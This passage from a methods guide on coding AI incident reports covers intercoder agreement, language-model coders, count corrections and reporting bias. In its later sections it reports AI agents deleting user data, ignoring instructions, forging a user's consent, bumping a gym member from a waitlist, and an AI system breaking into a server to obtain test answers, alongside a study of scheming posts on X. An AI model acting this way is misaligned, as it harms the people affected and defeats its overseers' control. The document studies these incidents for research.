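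Bouke attributes the coders' disagreement over feasibility to a gap in the incident reports rather than a coding error. The gap is real, but a codebook can still specify how much evidence a definite answer needs. Bouke added such a rule for safe stopping. Coders may now answer "no" only if the source states that the agent continued, and they answer "unknown" if this information is missing. The kappa of 0.62 predates the rule, so it doesn't show how well coders agree under it. Measuring that would require coders to apply the rule independently to cases they haven't yet discussed.

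### How much agreement is enough

Many researchers look for an alpha of at least 0.80 and treat results between 0.67 and 0.80 as tentative. Both cut-offs come from *Content Analysis*, a textbook by Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar who developed alpha. They are conventions, and no calculation shows that conclusions become safe at 0.80. Krippendorff wrote that the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. More disagreement is acceptable in a study meant to suggest ideas for further research than in one that a regulator will use to write rules.

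The verbal labels for kappa are not fixed either. In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed calling values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they admitted these bands were arbitrary. *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025), a UCSB Research Data Services guide for students and researchers, labels the same bands "fair", "moderate" and "strong". The hypothetical kappa of 0.53 is therefore "fair" in the UCSB guide and "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, where its interval runs from "slight" to "almost perfect".

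Jiao and colleagues apply Krippendorff's cut-offs to their own results and call every finding that depends on failure codes provisional. Their abstract omits this qualifier when it states that harm to children occurs mostly alongside failures of deployment, governance and misuse "rather than model defects", although that finding depends on failure codes.

That finding, however, may be more reliable than an alpha of 0.67 suggests. The coders disagreed most over whether a failure violated contextual norms or governance rules, and over improper and malicious use. Neither kind of disagreement would turn a failure outside the model into a model defect. Agreement on whether the failure lay in the model at all would be the most informative figure, and Jiao and colleagues could calculate it from their existing codes. Agreement can be much higher on a broader question like this. In a sample of 30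 from Bouke's audit of evaluations, the coders agreed on exactly how an evaluation treated safe stopping in 63% of cases (kappa 0.40), but on whether it recorded safe stopping at all in 87% (kappa 0.73).

A good kappa doesn't guarantee that two coders' totals will be close, either. In the study by Popchanovska and colleagues, both annotators gave the label "testing and auditing" to 43 records, and the second annotator gave it to 14 more. Kappa was 0.83, above any common threshold, yet the second annotator's total was a third higher than the first's. The hypothetical coders had a kappa of only 0.53, but their totals of 22 and 20 were close because most of their disagreements canceled out.

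Coding errors in opposite directions can cancel out, which is one reason to agree with *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, that a low kappa doesn't automatically make a label useless. But canceling helps only with totals. If a researcher wants to know whether agents with too much access caused larger losses, errors in both directions will tend to hide the relationship.

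### The case against agreement scores

Some qualitative researchers, notably the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, think that measuring agreement is a mistake. In their method, reflexive thematic analysis, a researcher reads the material repeatedly and develops an interpretation, drawing on their own knowledge and perspective. Braun and Clarke argue that there is no single correct code for two people to converge on. Agreement may show only that two coders have learned to read in the same way. Aiming for a high score can also push researchers toward shallow codes, because it is easier to agree on whether a user mentioned a backup than on why the user trusted the agent.

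Suppose a researcher interviews the people behind the 30 hypothetical deletions. One reader of the transcripts might see people who had handed over responsibility, while another might see people too rushed to check. Both readings could be insightful, and calculating kappa wouldn't show which is better. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) raises the same difficulty with autoethnography, in which researchers study their own experience and a second coder would have a hard time replacing them.

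In *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020), Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe acknowledge that agreement checks are controversial but argue that the checks make coding more systematic and easier to explain to others. Coders who know that someone will compare their answers have a reason to write down what they mean by a category. The comparison also reveals disagreements that the team can learn from, whether or not anyone publishes the score.

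The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different kinds of study in mind. Reporting that 21 of 30 agents had too much access implies that another careful person would get roughly the same number. That claim needs evidence, even if one accepts Braun and Clarke's argument. Their argument does apply to the interpretive part of an accident study, such as explaining why people approved commands they hadn't read. There the researcher can support the interpretation with quotations and discuss passages that don't fit it. Problems arise when a study starts with loose, personal themes and then counts them as if they were measurements.

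Even in a counting study, the disagreements can be more informative than the agreement score. *Modernizing Ground Truth* describes recent work that treats "disagreement as data" and analyzes the reasons coders give. In the hypothetical study, the six disputed cases might all involve agents that used a developer's own password. The problem would then be an unclear idea of what access a task "needs", which further training of the coders wouldn't fix.

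### Agreeing and being wrong

Reliability means coders get consistent results, while validity means the codes capture what the study set out to measure. Coders can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *Modernizing Ground Truth* gives the example of student engagement in class. Annotators who go by visible signs such as speaking up may agree almost every time but consistently miss the students who are following quietly.

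In *Evaluation Blindness*, the outside engineer and the study's author agreed on all 20 incidents, for a kappa of 1.00. Two of these incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had made up. Both coders classified them by their consequence, legal liability, rather than by their mechanism, model error. Anyone who used the codes to count model errors would miss both incidents and could not detect the omission from the kappa. Twenty matches in a row also don't prove that the coders would always agree. If their true rate of agreement were 86%, they would still match on all 20 incidents about 5% of the time.

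Simple rules can raise reliability while lowering validity. When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that came first in the incident summary. Two coders can apply this rule with hardly any disagreement, which may have contributed to the kappa of 0.89. But if an engineer began a summary with the symptom that set off the alarm and described the underlying fault later, both coders would record the symptom as the cause.

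Coders can also agree because they share the same incomplete sources. Two coders who had only the 2018 press coverage of the Uber crash in Tempe might both have recorded the disabled emergency braking as the main cause, whereas the NTSB later named the operator's inattention.

Hindsight can also mislead both coders in the same way, since they know that every agent in the hypothetical study deleted something. As with a single accident, a third person who doesn't know the outcomes can test for this by reviewing only the agents' tasks and permissions, mixed with those from uneventful sessions. If that person finds too much access far less often than the coders did, the coders' figure of 21 out of 30 partly reflects hindsight.

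Accidents with complete records allow a more direct check. The coders first code each accident from the public reports alone, and the researcher then compares their answers with the permission logs. If the coders agree that the agent had too much access in five such accidents but the logs show this in only three, the count of 21 is probably too high, however well the coders agreed.

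## Using language models as coders

Two people can code 30 accidents in a few days, but few teams could code thousands by hand. Several recent studies therefore have language models do most of the coding. The models' codes need the same checks as a person's, and a few more, because models can agree closely with each other and still be wrong.

### From codebook to corpus

Researchers usually turn the codebook into a prompt and ask the model for a label and a supporting quotation for each case. They compare its labels with those of human coders on a sample, then run the model on the full corpus.

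Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, published a codebook that also serves as the prompt for a language model. To find out whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused, they had to code the type of risk and the companies involved in 9,001 incidents. They instruct the model to use only the supplied records and articles, and to check the database editors' labels instead of copying them. The model must support every label with a word-for-word quotation, and the label is void if the quotation isn't in the source. If no passage supports an answer, the model must code "unknown".

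A simple program can catch invented facts by checking that each quotation exists, but it can't check whether the quotation supports the label. For one of the hypothetical deletions, a model might correctly quote "the agent had full access" and code "no approval step", although an agent with full access may still have to ask before each command. People need to read at least some of the quotations alongside the labels.

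Limiting what the model sees can also help. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version of the AI Incident Tracker, an MIT project that automatically codes incidents in the AIID. One request to a Claude model produced a list of harms and the risk categories. A separate request for a severity rating included only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. Spot checks still suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and Mylius advised readers to treat the trends as illustrative.

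The human coders should work from the same instructions as the model, as they did in the study by Popchanovska and colleagues. Otherwise, the two may disagree only because their instructions differed.

### A pilot with ten incidents

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test of the tracker. The team picked 10 incidents, one from each of the seven broad kinds of risk in MIT's taxonomy and one more from each of the three most common kinds. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research coded the incidents separately, using only the database's reports. The reviewers then agreed on a final set of codes, and the team compared eight models' codes with it.

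The reviewers often disagreed. For ordered ratings, MIT measured agreement with a weighted kappa, whose penalty grows with the square of the gap between two ratings. Kappa was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for the EU AI Act risk level, which runs from minimal to unacceptable.

With the original prompt, all eight models agreed with the consensus on causes more than the reviewers had agreed with each other. Several also did so on severity. The models did much worse on the EU risk level, where four of them (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) scored below zero, meaning less agreement than expected by chance. But each model had only 10 ratings, and MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

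The team then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations for their risk levels, especially the wrong ones, and to suggest five clarifications to the prompt. They tested each clarification alone and all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every set of categories. MIT concludes that coding by language models has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline".

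However, the baseline measures how often two individuals agree, not how accurate they are, whereas the models' scores measure agreement with a consensus. Suppose two reviewers each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If their consensus is always right, a model that is right 70% of the time will beat this baseline despite being less accurate than either reviewer.

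Comparing the model with each person separately is fairer. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) did this for two questions put to an incident database. On injuries involving automated vehicles, the average kappa was 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. On chatbots, the averages were 0.81 and 0.68. These averages come from a few pairs of raters and a single run of one model, and the paper calls the comparison a sanity check.

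### Why a revised prompt needs fresh cases

MIT revised its prompt on the same 10 incidents it used to score the result. A clarification to the prompt can correct the answers on those incidents without helping on any others. If one of the 10 involved a spreadsheet, for example, the rule "a spreadsheet counts as a database" could raise the score by a tenth even if it applied to no other incident.

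Picking the best of several prompts also inflates the score. Suppose six prompts would each code 60% of all incidents correctly. On a sample of 10, each has a 17% chance of getting at least eight right by luck. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one of the six would do so is 67%. Real prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, so the true chance is lower, but the selected prompt's score will still tend to be too high.

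In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which AIID incidents happened at work. Two researchers coded a random sample of 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.79 between them and 0.66 between the model and their consensus. After the team examined the model's errors and added rules to the prompt, kappa on the same 100 incidents rose to 0.85. They then used the revised prompt on all 1,256 incidents. The improvement is probably partly real, since a few lucky fixes matter less with 100 cases than with 10. But 0.85 is likely to be higher than the kappa on the other 1,156 incidents, because the team revised the prompt to correct errors in the same sample they used to test it.

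To test a prompt on cases that did not shape it, researchers need to divide the human-coded cases before starting. They can revise the prompt as often as they like on one part, then stop changing it and score it once on the rest. If they revise it again after seeing the score, they need new cases for the next test. The scoring sample also has to be large enough. Eight correct answers out of 10 are compatible with a true accuracy of 49% to 94%, while 80 out of 100 are compatible with 71% to 87%. MIT plans a larger study and will keep some human-reviewed incidents out of the prompt revisions.

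### Two studies coded mostly by models

Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 code all their incidents. On 100 of them, it agreed with a human coder at a kappa of 0.92. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a tenth of the incidents, and the researchers settled the disagreements by hand. Over three runs, kappa between the two models was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, but 0.66 to 0.84 for the organization that deployed the system.

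The 0.92 is far above anything in the MIT pilot, but the tasks were different. Assigning severity and legal risk levels takes a lot of judgment, while Allmendinger and colleagues mostly coded facts stated in the reports, with detailed rules for close calls. Their figure also combines several labels, so one label could have scored much lower. Because they had only one human coder, they couldn't measure how well two people would have agreed.

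Their main finding seems fairly robust to coding errors. They had company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents, and in half of these incidents the company had never disclosed that type of risk. When they replaced the 24 types with seven broad groups, the share fell only to 42%, so confusion between similar types can't explain most of the result.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which reports the ROGUE-AI study, coded 253 incidents involving AI agents before replaying some of them in simulations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash labeled each incident separately with the same prompt. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.65 on whether a decision by the agent caused the harm to 0.88 on who the attacker was, if anyone. The two models disagreed on at least one label in 134 incidents, and a third model, GPT-5.6-luna, arbitrated.

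Two further checks found different levels of agreement with the final labels. One of the researchers read 30 random incidents and agreed with the attacker and root cause labels in all of them. GPT-5.6-luna then recoded the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, without seeing the labels, and matched the root cause in 55 (76%, kappa 0.70). If the true rate of agreement were 76%, 30 matches in a row would happen about once in 3,000 tries. The researcher probably had the labels in view, so the blind recoding is more informative, but GPT-5.6-luna had already served as arbiter and was therefore not fully independent.

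### When models agree

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. An ambiguous rule in a shared prompt may lead them to the same wrong answer. Like human coders, they may also rely on the same inaccurate source. Wang, Alam and colleagues found a headline reporting that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Two models given only the headline would probably both have coded the deletion as an AI accident.

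Models tend to make the same errors even without a bad prompt or source. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

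Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which goes into this formula:

effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

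This gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would almost always have been right.

When two models make the same errors, they agree more often, and comparing their labels reveals fewer mistakes. The table compares independent errors with errors correlated as strongly as Kohli found, assuming each model gets 20% of yes-or-no labels wrong.

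| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| The models agree | 68% of cases | 81% of cases |
| They are wrong when they agree | 6% of the time | 13% of the time |

The models disagree less often in the second column, so a researcher who checked only the disagreements would miss more errors. Incident coding may have a different correlation from Kohli's task, but the remedy is still to have a person also check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

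Running one model several times reveals even less about accuracy, because every run has the same blind spots. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer across three runs 94% of the time on average, but that figure measures only consistency. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed runs in which models answered each difficult science question 50 times. GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Its error rate would probably be lower on incident reports, which are easier to understand. Repeat runs are still useful for finding cases whose codes change from run to run, which need a human reader.

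### Correcting the counts

Once researchers know how often a model errs, they can correct its totals. They need two error rates from the human-coded sample. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model labels, and specificity is the share of all other cases that it correctly leaves unlabeled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

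true share = (labeled share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model codes 1,000 accidents and labels 20% of them "no backup", with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. The true share is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.75, or about 13%. About 133 accidents therefore had no backup, and the model labeled 113 of them correctly. It also mislabeled 87 of the other 867, which brings the total to 200. More than two in five of the "no backup" labels were wrong, even though the sensitivity and specificity both look good.

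The corrected figure can be very uncertain. If the error rates come from a sample of 100 accidents, about 87 of them will have had a backup, and a specificity of 0.90 measured on 87 cases has a 95% interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.94. The formula gives a true share of about 3% at the low end of that interval and 18% at the high end. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to barely more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

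*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that the error rates used to correct a model's labels must also apply to the cases being corrected, which a bigger sample of the wrong kind of case won't ensure. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three models vote on the category of each of 6,639 incidents and checked samples by hand. (OWASP is a nonprofit that works on software security.) The share of correct labels ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. A single error rate for the whole study would have badly distorted the ranking of categories, so they corrected each category separately. Most of the incidents came from technical security advisories, and 342 came from a collection based on news stories. All 323 of their dedicated checks of label accuracy used the advisories, so the corrections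 for the news stories rest largely on assumptions.

### Correction by random sampling

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose a correction that avoids this problem. Researchers choose cases for hand coding at random from the corpus itself, and they must know every case's chance of selection. In its simplest form, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the correction for a hand-coded case is

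corrected value = model's label + (hand code − model's label) ÷ chance of selection

Accidents that researchers don't hand-code keep the model's label. Suppose researchers hand-code a random 100 of the 1,000 accidents and find nine false "no backup" labels and two "no backup" accidents that the model missed. Because each accident had a 0.1 chance of selection, each false label subtracts 10 from the model's total of 200 and each miss adds 10, which gives 200 − 90 + 20 = 130 accidents, or 13%.

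The 95% interval around this figure is about 7% to 19%. The 100 hand-coded accidents alone would also give 13%, with only a slightly wider interval, so the model's labels on the other 900 add very little here. The full method of Egami and colleagues first uses the hand-coded cases to estimate how much to trust each label. This would reduce the margin of error from 6 percentage points to about 5, though a more accurate model would reduce it more than this.

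The method is most valuable for comparisons, since a model's errors may depend on what a study compares. For example, stories about large losses may emphasize missing safeguards, and a model might then code "no backup" too often when the loss was large. That would make backups and losses appear linked even if they weren't. In one of Egami and colleagues' simulations, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

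### How the choice of model can change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often errors like these lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social science coding tasks, using several prompts for each task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Judged against the results from human codes, the conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time with the largest models and about 50% with the smallest. For results near the threshold of statistical significance, the error rate was nearly 70%.

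The danger is greater if a researcher tries several models and prompts and keeps the result they like. For 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. For 68% of the true effects, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3. Current models probably make fewer errors, but Baumann and colleagues found that even very accurate models sometimes led to false conclusions. They recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

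Human codes gave the best protection against false positives. With 100 human codes and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added model labels without a correction. Corrections like Egami and colleagues' also reduced false positives, but they increased the rate of missed true effects by up to 60 percentage points.

### When to code by hand

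A corpus of 30 accidents is usually better coded by hand. Checking the model properly would require human codes for most of the corpus, and once people have coded all 30 accidents, the study can simply use their codes. Correcting the model's totals wouldn't work well either, because the error rates would depend on a handful of cases. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to film recommendations, using a specificity estimated from only three examples, and three of the four corrected shares fell below zero.

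Small studies also tend to need their own categories. Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook lists an agent deleting files as an example of one risk type, "lack of capability or robustness". A model using this codebook would probably put nearly all 30 hypothetical deletions in that category, which wouldn't help someone compare their causes.

A language model starts to save work when the corpus is several times larger than the sample people have to code by hand. If people code about 100 cases to score the model and some more to revise the prompt, the corpus probably needs at least several hundred accidents. The argument for using a model is stronger when the coder can find the answer in the report, such as whether anyone was injured, than when the coder has to infer a cause.

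In a smaller study, a model can still serve as an extra reader. After the two human coders have locked their codes and settled their disagreements, the researcher can have a model code the same 30 accidents and reread the records where its codes differ from theirs. The model might quote a line about an approval prompt that both coders overlooked. The researcher should also reread some of the other records, because checking only the disagreements can only move the codes toward the model's answers.

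## Which accidents get reported

Even perfect coding describes only the accidents that reached the corpus. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, an accident has to pass six filters to enter a public database. A data deletion could drop out at any of them:

| Filter | What has to happen | How a deletion might drop out (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | The agent deletes old photos that nobody opens for years |
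| Attribution | Someone recognizes the harm as an AI failure | The owner blames a syncing error |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The service erases its logs before anyone looks |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The company restores a backup and tells nobody |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | The only account is on a small Polish forum |
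| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The account doesn't establish that an AI system was involved |

The first two filters make an accident more likely to be reported when the people harmed can see what the AI system did. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a personal AI agent in Australia that removed a gym member from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place. Without the agent's later apology, the member might never have learned that an AI was involved.

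Slow, widespread harm is even harder to detect and attribute. The framework paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the problem.

Companies probably don't disclose a large number of the events they know about. Parekh's *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behavior in September 2026. Many of these may have been harmless, but the AIID held only about 1,500 incidents of all kinds in June 2026. Companies also seldom give their own account of an incident once it is public. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards,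 Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of incidents added to the AIID since it began tracking responses in 2023 had an official response.

Which accidents enter the AIID depends on a fairly small group of people. In the first half of 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they come across, so the database's coverage partly reflects what they read. The OECD's monitor covers far more news, but news coverage still favors sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking people who can make themselves heard.

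Incident databases can miss almost all cases of a harm that happens in private. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that AI chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025. A search of the AIID for that year found 12 matching records, some of which covered many conversations. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. The 4 million figure is a rough estimate that applies OpenAI's data to every chatbot. Even if it were a hundred times too high, the databases would still have individual records of very few of these conversations.

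### How reporting changes a percentage

Unreported accidents wouldn't bias percentages if every kind of accident were equally likely to go unreported. In the hypothetical corpus, coders agreed that the agent had more access than its task needed in 21 of 30 accidents, or 70%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for percentages from small samples, is 52% to 83%. Its calculation assumes that the 30 accidents are a random sample of all such accidents, so it accounts for chance variation but not for uneven reporting.

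Suppose accidents with excess access are *r* times as likely to be reported as the others. Then the share among all accidents is

true share = (21 ÷ r) ÷ (21 ÷ r + 9)

| How often accidents with excess access are reported, compared with others | True share with excess access |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 82% |
| Equally often | 70% |
| Twice as often | 54% |
| Five times as often | 32% |

Small differences at each filter can produce large differences in reporting, because the probabilities of passing multiply. If accidents with excess access were 12% more likely than others to pass each of the six filters, they would be reported about twice as often (1.12⁶ = 1.97). If they were 31% more likely to pass each one, they would be reported about five times as often.

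Reporting bias could make excess access look more or less common in accidents than it is. An agent that can reach a live database can destroy more than one confined to a test folder, and reporters prefer large losses. But a company that gave an agent too much access may keep quiet out of embarrassment. A researcher who can't settle which effect is stronger can still calculate how strong the bias would have to be to overturn a finding. The claim that most such accidents involve excess access fails if accidents with excess access are more than 2.3 times as likely to be reported as those without it (21 ÷ 9).

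Collecting more accidents in the same way would narrow the interval but not correct for uneven reporting. With 2,100 cases of excess access among 3,000 accidents, the interval would shrink to 68% to 72%, but if those cases were twice as likely to be reported as others, the true share would still be 54%. Recording how each accident became public is more useful. If news stories, forum posts and companies' own reports all show about 70%, uneven reporting is a less likely explanation, although all three could share the same bias.

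### Harm and autonomy in the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues recorded how each of the 487 disclosures in their registry became public, which explains much of the pattern in outcomes. Their main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action. Generative systems produce text, code or images, so this group excludes self-driving cars. Somebody suffered harm in 81 of these records (24%). In most of the others, a researcher had shown that harm was possible.

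The ordinary 95% interval is 20% to 29%, but it is calculated as if every record were independent, when many of the records come from the same few websites. Kumar and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 new samples of websites, keeping each site's records together, and recalculated the share each time. The resulting interval is wider, at 15% to 38%.

Removing sources had a larger effect. The largest source, an independent security research site, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Without it, the share of records involving real harm rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. These figures show how much the share depends on who publishes, but none of them is a corrected estimate of how often agents cause harm. If security researchers had posted another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would have been 19% with no change in agents'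 behavior.

The registry also appears to show that more autonomous agents are more dangerous. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records in which a person had to approve important actions and in 54% of those in which the agent was fully autonomous. Someone who wanted evidence for approval steps might quote these two numbers. Splitting the records by how they became public gives a very different picture:

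| Autonomy shown in the event | All records with real harm | Attacks and failures in actual use | Vulnerability reports and research demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval needed | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Attacks and failures in actual use nearly always involved harm, whatever the agent's level of autonomy, while vulnerability reports and demonstrations almost never did. Researchers normally design demonstrations not to hurt anyone, and a failure in actual use is much more likely to become public if it does damage. Harm is common in the records of fully autonomous agents mainly because 56% of those records come from actual use, compared with 8% for agents that needed approval.

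As a further check on the full catalog, Kumar and colleagues calculated what the shares would be if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes. The results were 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that needed approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. The steep rise disappears, but these figures don't measure the effect of autonomy well either, because some depend on one or two records. Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but we can't tell from the registry, because it has almost no record of the occasions when an approval step prevented harm.

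### A fivefold rise on X

Accident reports can still show a trend if the reporting bias stays constant. If people always report one accident in ten, reports double when accidents double. But reporting can change at the same time as the accidents, which makes trends harder to identify.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, tried to separate the two in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched X for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share. They also counted related behavior, such as openly ignoring an instruction. They found about 3.4 million posts with an image or a link to a chat. One language model narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. After merging duplicates, they had 698 incidents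 with a score of at least 5.

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents scoring 5 or more | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Possible reports | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts that mention AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The proportion of possible reports with credible evidence nearly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. If incidents had risen only because people were talking more about misbehaving AI, the number of possible reports should have risen about as fast as the number of incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the rise in incidents may reflect more scheming in the real world, because of a change in the models, heavier use of agents, or both. They acknowledge that better reporting could also explain it, and that their method can't reliably track changes in how inclined models are to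 scheme.

The comparison makes it unlikely that general interest in AI explains the whole increase, but it leaves out at least three other possibilities.

The first explanation is that people were using agents much more. Several coding models came out during the five months, along with OpenClaw, a free framework for running personal agents. Complaints about AI are a poor measure of agent use, since people can complain about a chatbot without ever running an agent. If agent use grew fivefold, the number of incidents could have grown fivefold too, with no change in how agents behaved.

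Evidence may also have become easier to post. A score of 5 requires a clear transcript or screenshot, and coding agents usually show their commands on screen. As more developers used them, more complaints would have come with usable evidence. If agent use grew twice as fast as discussion, and users became 45% more likely to attach a good screenshot, the proportion of credible reports would be multiplied by 2.9, roughly the increase in the study.

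Finally, users may have learned what to look for. Someone who has read about an agent that forged its user's consent is more likely to notice the same behavior and post about it.

The count is also sensitive to the cutoff, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score included. Checking whether the number of higher-scoring incidents, 182 in total, rose as quickly would show how much the result depends on borderline cases. The study's statistical tests make it very unlikely that the increase was due to chance, but they can't show what caused it.

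The direction of a trend can depend on what incident coverage is compared with. The OECD notes on its monitor that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

### The figures for July 2026

The Centre continues to count incidents on X through its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, and its headline gives a total of 1,664 for 2026. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents July as a record.

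There were 10.0 incidents a day in the last month of the original study, 5.3 in June and about 9.9 in July, which may have been a record for a calendar month. If the Observatory's method stayed the same, the daily number roughly halved between early March and June and then returned to its earlier level, which looks more like a series of peaks than steady growth.

Publicity may have contributed to the July peak. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* traces a series of company disclosures to a story that month about an OpenAI system that broke into another company's server to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Users who read the story may have become more likely to post about their own agents. Anthropic's disclosure can't explain much of the peak because it came on July 30 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Daily counts from before and after the OpenAI story would help test whether publicity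 had an effect.

The Observatory's researchers say posts on X give only a partial picture and probably understate the problem. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. A nurse or a bank clerk whose AI tool ignores an instruction is less likely to appear in the data and may not be allowed to share a screenshot.

Other collections give a very different impression of the same summer. Atherton reported that the AIID added 148 incident numbers of all kinds from May to July, while the Observatory counted 464 incidents in June and July alone. Many of these would not qualify for the AIID because they did no harm. The OECD's monitor recorded the news about July's total as a single incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

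### Estimating how many accidents are missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method, called capture-recapture, also works for lists of accidents under certain conditions.

Suppose the 30 hypothetical accidents came from two sources. One found 20 and the other found 15, with 5 in common. The second source therefore found a quarter of the accidents on the first list. If it also found a quarter of all accidents, its 15 imply a total of 60:

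estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

By this estimate, the corpus is missing half of the accidents. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on an overlap of only five accidents. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to 55, with a rough 95% interval from 30, the number already found, to about 83.

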